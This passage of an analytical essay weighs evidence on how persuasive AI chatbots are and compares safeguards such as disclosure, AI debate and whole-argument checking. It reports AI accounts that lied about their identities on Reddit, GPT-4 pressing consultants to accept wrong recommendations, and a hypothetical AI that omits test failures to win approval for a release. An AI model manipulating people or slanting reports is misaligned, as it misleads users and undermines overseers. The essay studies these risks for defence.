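One field experiment points the other way. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of ordinary users. Nobody had paid these readers or told them they were in a study. The accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim in one case and a trauma counsellor in another. A ban on claimed feelings would have blocked some of this deception.

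Linch thinks ordinary experiments understate what the models can do, because OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile on material from the same forum. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's figure came from contractors who judged the quality of the arguments, not from changed minds. But the Reddit result shows that AI can persuade outside a paid survey when readers have come looking for arguments and are already paying attention.

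Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world. He rates AI's persuasiveness in real-world settings somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. He also notes that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office work has, and far more slowly than software engineers did. Slow adoption is only indirect evidence, since a sales department may worry about its reputation or the law, but it would be surprising if these models could triple donations.

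### When people come to the AI themselves

The difficulty of getting people's attention limits a campaign that sends messages to strangers, but it hardly matters for an assistant that people open every day to ask about a rash, a contract or an election. This is the obvious reply to Tadepalli and Simon, and it depends on whether ordinary answers influence people when nobody has told the model to persuade.

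In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) checked how often such answers contain persuasive techniques. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had five models answer them in simulated conversations, with a language model playing the user. Of 7,657 replies, all but three contained at least one technique from a list of 40. Among popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% did.

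The near-perfect score is less alarming than it looks. The list includes logical appeals, so a reply that gives a reason for its advice can count as using a technique. A chatbot's long answer also has room for more techniques than a two-line comment. The users were simulated, so the audit can't show whether real people would have changed their minds.

The mix of techniques is more useful for judging the restriction. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human ones, while framing appeared in 34.3% and about 5%, respectively. People used negative emotion and personal testimony more than the models did. The models shifted clearly towards emotional appeals only in conversations about mental health, where 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. On most subjects, then, the everyday output of these models already persuades in the way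 the restriction would permit.

Some evidence suggests that such answers move people. In the spoken experiment, GPT-4o shifted opinions on feminism slightly even when the researchers gave it no position to defend. Tomaino, whose research began by asking whether people could adopt AI's biases, found that people argued less against a machine.

Fading effects are also less reassuring when people use assistants every day. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with an assistant once a month, each conversation adds 10 points to the shift in their view, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The shift would level off at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. Real gains would probably be smaller, because people get used to arguments they have already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they have not yet tested repeated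 conversations.

Ordinary influence becomes dangerous only when it pushes many people in the same direction. If an assistant nudges one user towards a view and the next user away from it, the nudges mostly cancel out across a population. They add up when one company's model favours the same view in millions of conversations, whether by design or by accident.

### Consultants who argued back

Professionals who rely on AI are supposed to question its answers. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees questioned GPT-4's answers. They were using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers, including Kate Kellogg of MIT, logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

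When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept its conclusion. If they persisted, it mixed claims of credibility, further reasoning and friendly talk about what "we" had found. Kellogg's team calls this pattern persuasion bombing, and it occurred even when the recommendation was wrong.

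Some of this may be less sinister than the name suggests, since a model asked to justify an answer will supply justifications. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong answer, so the study describes the pressure on them but not its effect.

It does expose a weakness in the common safety practice of checking a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot about it, which gives the system another chance to argue. Emotion-free output would remove the apologies, the flattery and the talk of partnership, but it would leave the many statistics the chatbot opens with, which a consultant would probably find hardest to dismiss.

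### Bigger models or better training?

If today's systems have modest effects outside the laboratory, the danger depends on how much more persuasive they will become. The *Science* experiments offer several estimates. Developers can make a model larger and train it on more text, which takes more computing power ("compute"). They can also change its post-training, the further training that shapes how it behaves.

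Hackenburg and colleagues tried one form of post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply will change the reader's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model rated highest.

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more compute, all models | 1.59 pp |
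| Ten times more compute, open models with identical post-training | 1.83 pp |
| Ten times more compute, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp (not significant) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | 2.32 pp |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 pp (not significant) |
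| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the gap between them most likely came from OpenAI's post-training. That gap is more than twice the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, though OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the model more persuasive. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on these experiments, also expects post-training to matter more than size in future.

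The reward model added much less to the persuasiveness of the commercial systems. The researchers suspect that those systems write such similar drafts that choosing between them makes little difference. Personalisation also had a weak effect, but the models had only a person's opening view, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with a year of someone's messages would have far more information about them.

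Making a model larger adds even less to the persuasiveness of single messages. Bocconi University describes a 2025 study in which nearly 26,000 Americans read 200-word arguments by 24 models. The average message moved opinion by 5.77 points, about as much as a human-written one, and the researchers predicted that a model ten times larger than the biggest would move it less than one point further. Large models did better mainly because they more reliably produced a coherent message on the right topic. Once the researchers adjusted for that, size made no difference. A better model has more room to do better in conversation, where it also has to answer objections it couldn't have foreseen.

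General ability also predicts persuasiveness poorly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that Grok 4 was the weakest persuader in both of the paper's experiments, even though it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

The same paper complicates the finding that information persuades best. The information prompt from the *Science* experiments made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 points with a plain instruction to persuade, and by 11 with the information prompt. A prompt that makes one generation of models more persuasive may therefore not work for the next. Across all the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with changes of opinion, but urging people to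 take concrete action did. These are correlations, and a model may urge action mainly on people who already seem convinced.

### Is there a ceiling?

If the current trend holds, more compute alone would not produce strong superhuman persuasion. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so raising the average effect from 12 points to 50 would take 24 tenfold increases, which is not feasible. But the trend is based on models from 2025 and earlier in conversations of about nine minutes, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from a different kind of training.

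Averages can also hide the rare, extreme effects that matter most here. A system with an ordinary average effect could still talk one person in a thousand into something extraordinary, and these experiments would not reveal it. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start of the expert contests, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. That is a considerable lead, but about half of the opponents did not change sides, and human persuaders could win over many of those who did.

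Reading speed is one reason to expect a ceiling on persuasion, because an AI that persuades by making more claims soon needs more time than the reader has. If making three times as many claims explains all of the unrestricted AI's 4.2-point lead over the version held to human pace, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. In a typical conversation, the AI already wrote about 1,900 words, which take more than nine minutes to read. Twice as many would take 19 minutes, longer than the whole conversation usually lasted.

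Progress between 2025 and 2026 looks consistent with this. The best version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in the *Science* experiments, and the much more capable models in the expert contests moved people by about 13. The issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but general ability grew faster than persuasive effect.

The best reply is that an AI could improve in more than volume. The coached debaters needed far fewer claims than the restricted AI, perhaps because they chose their arguments better. A system that chose arguments as well as the debaters and wrote as fast as the AI might beat both. It could learn to choose well from people's real reactions. Researchers have to pay a person for every conversation, but a company with hundreds of millions of daily users collects reactions for free. The company could also train a model on its effect on users over several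 weeks, whereas the reward model scored only the next reply.

Human history also shows that persuasion extends far beyond what a 14-minute chat can measure. Linch's examples of the most persuasive people include statesmen and the founder of a religion, who worked through alliances, reputations and years of contact with their followers. If a few people could do this, AI's limit is at least that high, and an AI could maintain thousands of such relationships at once. Linch considers it reasonably likely that AI will significantly exceed the best human persuaders in the near future.

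Neither side has a test to cite. The argument for a ceiling depends on one mechanism, and there may be others. The argument against it depends on training that nobody has reported doing. Expert opinion on timing has also been shifting. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research, mainly because he expects that research to speed up greatly.

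### A whole electorate

To shift mass opinion, a system needs a large audience, and its effect has to last until people vote, even as rivals argue the other side. Campaign chatbots currently lack a large audience. Only 1.7% of voters reply to them, so even doubling the effect on those voters would help little.

A widely used assistant is a more plausible route. Suppose that half of a country's voters discuss a policy with the same model, which consistently favors one side and shifts each of them toward it by the 1.9 points that persisted in the follow-up. Average support would move by about one point, which is several times what the texting campaign could have achieved and enough to matter in a close referendum. This estimate may be too high, because the AI in the follow-up had been trying hard to persuade, or too low, because people use assistants repeatedly.

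Competing assistants would weaken the influence of a slanted chatbot, and journalists and researchers could expose the slant by asking the same question a thousand times and publishing the results. The slant would have to be slight to escape notice, which would also limit its effect. The text-only and emotion-free rules would add almost no protection, since people would be reading plain answers to questions they had asked.

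### A few people with authority

The bottlenecks look different for an engineer who reads an AI's reports every morning, or an official whose briefings it drafts. The system already has access to them, and they have to pay attention to its output. If it has been right for months, they probably trust it too. The effect may only need to last until they act that afternoon. Nearly all of Tadepalli and Simon's reasons for doubting AI persuasion are absent here.

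These people have other protections instead. They usually know their subject, and they have colleagues, procedures and a job to lose. No experiment has tested whether someone in that position can be persuaded to seriously break the rules. The study of consultants comes closest, but it didn't measure what they decided.

A low chance of persuading any one person is less reassuring when a system can make many attempts. If an AI approached 20 people, each with an independent 3% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 46%. If each approach also had an independent 10% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 88%, and a single report might be enough to get the system switched off. These numbers are invented, but they show why the risk depends so much on whether people recognise an attempt to persuade them.

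A report that omits one of three test failures, or describes a delay as more dangerous than a release, is harder to recognise as persuasion than an open request to break a rule. An engineer who reads it may approve the release without feeling that anyone has tried to change their mind. Most engineers would expect such a report to be in plain, unemotional text anyway.

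## Which safeguards act on what the restriction leaves?

A text-only, emotion-free rule can't help the engineer whose AI-written report leaves out one of three test failures, because the report already follows the rule. To protect her, a safeguard has to act on something else, such as how the system chose its facts or what she knows about the system's purpose. The table compares emotional neutrality with seven other safeguards.

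| Safeguard | What it acts on | Evidence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional neutrality | Warmth and emotional appeals | No measurable loss of effect when an AI gave only facts about conspiracy theories | Facts, framing and selection |
| Shorter, slower replies | The volume of claims | AI's effect fell by 4.2 pp, or about 30% | A few well-chosen claims |
| Truth constraint | Invented evidence | The effect of promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 to 4.55 points | Misleading selections of true claims |
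| Presenting both sides | One-sided selection | Alternating search results removed the effect of biased rankings | False balance |
| AI-origin label | Mistaking a machine for a person | No measurable reduction in two experiments | Almost everything |
| Disclosure of purpose | Persuasion that people don't recognise | The shift in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3 | Aims that nobody discloses |
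| Independent second AI | Omitted evidence | People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate between AIs | Evidence that neither AI mentions |
| Training against persuasive aims | The attempt to persuade | GPT-5.2 refused or argued the other side in 78% of conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory | Slanted answers to ordinary requests |

The experiments measured different things, so the numbers can't rank the safeguards.

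### Labels and disclosures

A label can tell people that a machine wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2026) compared policy messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their views, their judgements of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

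Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. A label can therefore lower people's opinion of a source without reducing its influence on them.

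*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The bot used the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent card with an "AI-generated" label, and a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same card with the bot's instructions added, including which position to argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

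Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label added almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions, which did contain new information, argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were no angrier.

This fits Tomaino's finding that people normally argue less with a machine, which makes them easier to persuade. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people about arguing back only after they had given their new opinions, so the study can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift. Some people may also have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible.

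About half the effect survived even though people had just read that the bot would try to persuade them and conceal the attempt. The protection may weaken as people get used to such notices, and it depends on an honest account from whoever runs the bot. A slant that a model picked up during training won't appear in its instructions. The engineer's AI, for example, might be instructed only to summarise the test results.

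### Balanced answers

A rule that answers must present both sides acts directly on the choice of what to include. Epstein and colleagues' experiments with alternating search results show that it can work when there are two candidates and plenty of material about each. It works badly when the evidence strongly favors one side.

Suppose the assistant in the contractor example has to list as many late jobs as punctual ones. Ten of each cancel out, so the council's estimate of the probability that the contractor is reliable stays at 50%, although based on the full record, it should be 0.03%. A proportionate list of four punctual jobs and six late ones would lower the estimate to 31%. The totals, 40 on time and 60 late, would give the council the right answer and take less space than either list.

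A useful rule would require answers to reflect all the evidence rather than give each side equal space. Whoever enforces the rule has to know that evidence, which is easy when the answer is about a contractor's record and very hard when it is about a foreign war.

### Two AIs arguing

Another way to expose omissions is to give the other side its own advocate. In AI debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to mention whatever its opponent leaves out.

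Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the answers, that share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance.

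The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because the debate group started less accurate and finished only nine points ahead. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate helpful, in a setup where debaters could cite sources and judges could question the debaters.

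Even after a debate, people chose the false statement about 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

An AI judge would be much cheaper, but the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also gave some AI judges a true background belief and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted the right answer in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the first figure fell to 11.1% and the second rose to 27.8%. These results are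 a reason to choose a second system that differs from the first.

According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The engineer's case resembles the first, since a second AI could read the full test log for her. In one experiment the review covers, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

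### Checking the whole argument

Checking claims one at a time can't reveal the problem with the contractor's list of ten punctual jobs, because every entry is correct and the problem is the 90 jobs it leaves out.

To find the problem, a checker would have to:

1. Work out what the reader will probably conclude, even if the text never says it.
2. Obtain all the evidence the system had, including what it left out.
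3. Search separately for evidence that the system never looked for.
4. Ask how easily the system could have assembled the same case if the conclusion were false.
5. See how far the conclusion changes when the missing evidence goes back in.

Much of this is feasible for the engineer's report. Her company can store every test result where the AI can't edit it, and an ordinary program can compare the failures in the log with those in the report. If the log contains three failures and the report only two, she finds out before she approves the release. The fourth step still needs an expert, because a complete log of easy tests is weak evidence, as with the prosecutor's carefully chosen investigation.

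Open questions are harder to check. There is no complete log to consult on whether someone should take a medicine, so the checker must decide which studies are relevant. A biased checker could then mislead the reader in the same way as the original writer. Using checkers built by different companies would make a shared slant less likely, though the checkers may have learned from much of the same text.

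### Training models not to steer people

Developers can also try to remove the aim to manipulate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI also wants them to avoid steering users with an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a newer version in November 2026 and found it similar in philosophy and practice.

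Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories suggests that newer models can do much better, at least when the request is obviously suspect.

An employer's goal is harder to exclude because, according to OpenAI, users and developers can override most of the guidelines. A company may have good reasons to do so, such as wanting its chatbot to sell the company's own insurance. In the JANUS tests, an ordinary goal such as more sign-ups was enough to slant a summary.

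### What developers test for

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published test of manipulation, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro by text, or read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers gave two versions of the model a hidden goal. They told one to use specific manipulative techniques, and the other only to pursue its goal without deceiving people or inventing information.

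In the policy conversations, another AI checked the replies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the version not told to. Both versions changed policy beliefs more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance and health studies, however, telling the model to manipulate increased its effect on some measures.

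Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. But a model that used far fewer of these techniques was about as persuasive on policy, which is more evidence against relying on a ban on emotional appeals.

The eight techniques come from the catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues, but they don't include cherry-picking, which the catalogue also lists. A model could therefore mislead people only by choosing which facts to present and get a perfect score for avoiding manipulative techniques. The measures of belief change would still detect its influence.

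Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold based on a model's effect and the resulting harm, regardless of how the model communicates. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and classes it under misuse, meaning people using the model to cause harm. Separate provisions about models that evade human oversight would cover a model that slanted the engineer's report on its own initiative.

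OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as one of the main risks it tests for before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it limited those risks to ones that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures target what the models are used for more than how emotional or persuasive their output is.

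OpenAI argued that persuasion needs societal solutions, but Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The argument is reasonable for mass opinion, which usually shifts slowly and can shift back. OpenAI's criteria fit poorly when the target is an official, who may be unable to recall a dangerous system after being persuaded to release it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, lists harmful manipulation among the most serious risks. It describes this as strategic distortion of human behaviour, such as election interference, so the category is based on harm rather than tone. The framework sets capability levels for cyber attacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release. Monitoring can catch a network of accounts that repeat the same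 message, but it is less likely to detect a slanted answer in a private conversation.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of its models' cyber abilities rather than persuasion.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The ban therefore covers deception, and manipulation that doesn't appeal to emotion. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it applies only where significant harm results or is likely. A slanted summary of true facts would be hard to prosecute, because every sentence is accurate and the loss to each reader may be small.

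Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This addresses deception about what the system is, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests it will barely reduce persuasion. They see a better model in the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data, to explain how they chose the audience. Those rules address hidden purposes but do not cover chatbots.

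New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that the companion is an AI, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The laws target deception about what the companion is and harm to vulnerable people, but neither requires a companion to be less warm or less persuasive.

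### What the safeguards cost

Many of these safeguards would also make a chatbot less able to talk someone out of a dangerous diet. The best ones weaken misleading persuasion more than honest persuasion. The truth constraint seems to do this, since it left GPT-4o's debunking of conspiracy theories about as effective as before. Debate should also favour true claims if they are easier to defend, though the AI panels show that wrong views sometimes win.

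Warnings are less selective. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from those of most academic economists. Some read a warning that ChatGPT might be biased, and one version linked OpenAI's chief executive to the party they opposed. ChatGPT then tried to correct the participants' misconception, and the warnings made it less persuasive. Anyone who wanted to protect a false belief could use the same kind of warning.

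Disclosure also puts honest persuaders at a disadvantage. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the bot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A health agency that admitted its purpose would face this disapproval, but a fraudster could avoid it by lying, so disclosure rules need audits and penalties to enforce them.

Other safeguards make answers less useful. A strict word limit may cut the mention of a side effect along with the padding, and a model trained never to press a point may give a weak warning to someone about to make a serious mistake. A debate between two AIs can take 600 words to settle a choice between two statements, and checking the whole argument takes longer. Few people would want that for a recipe, but a hospital board could reasonably spend an afternoon on it before voting to close a dialysis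 unit.
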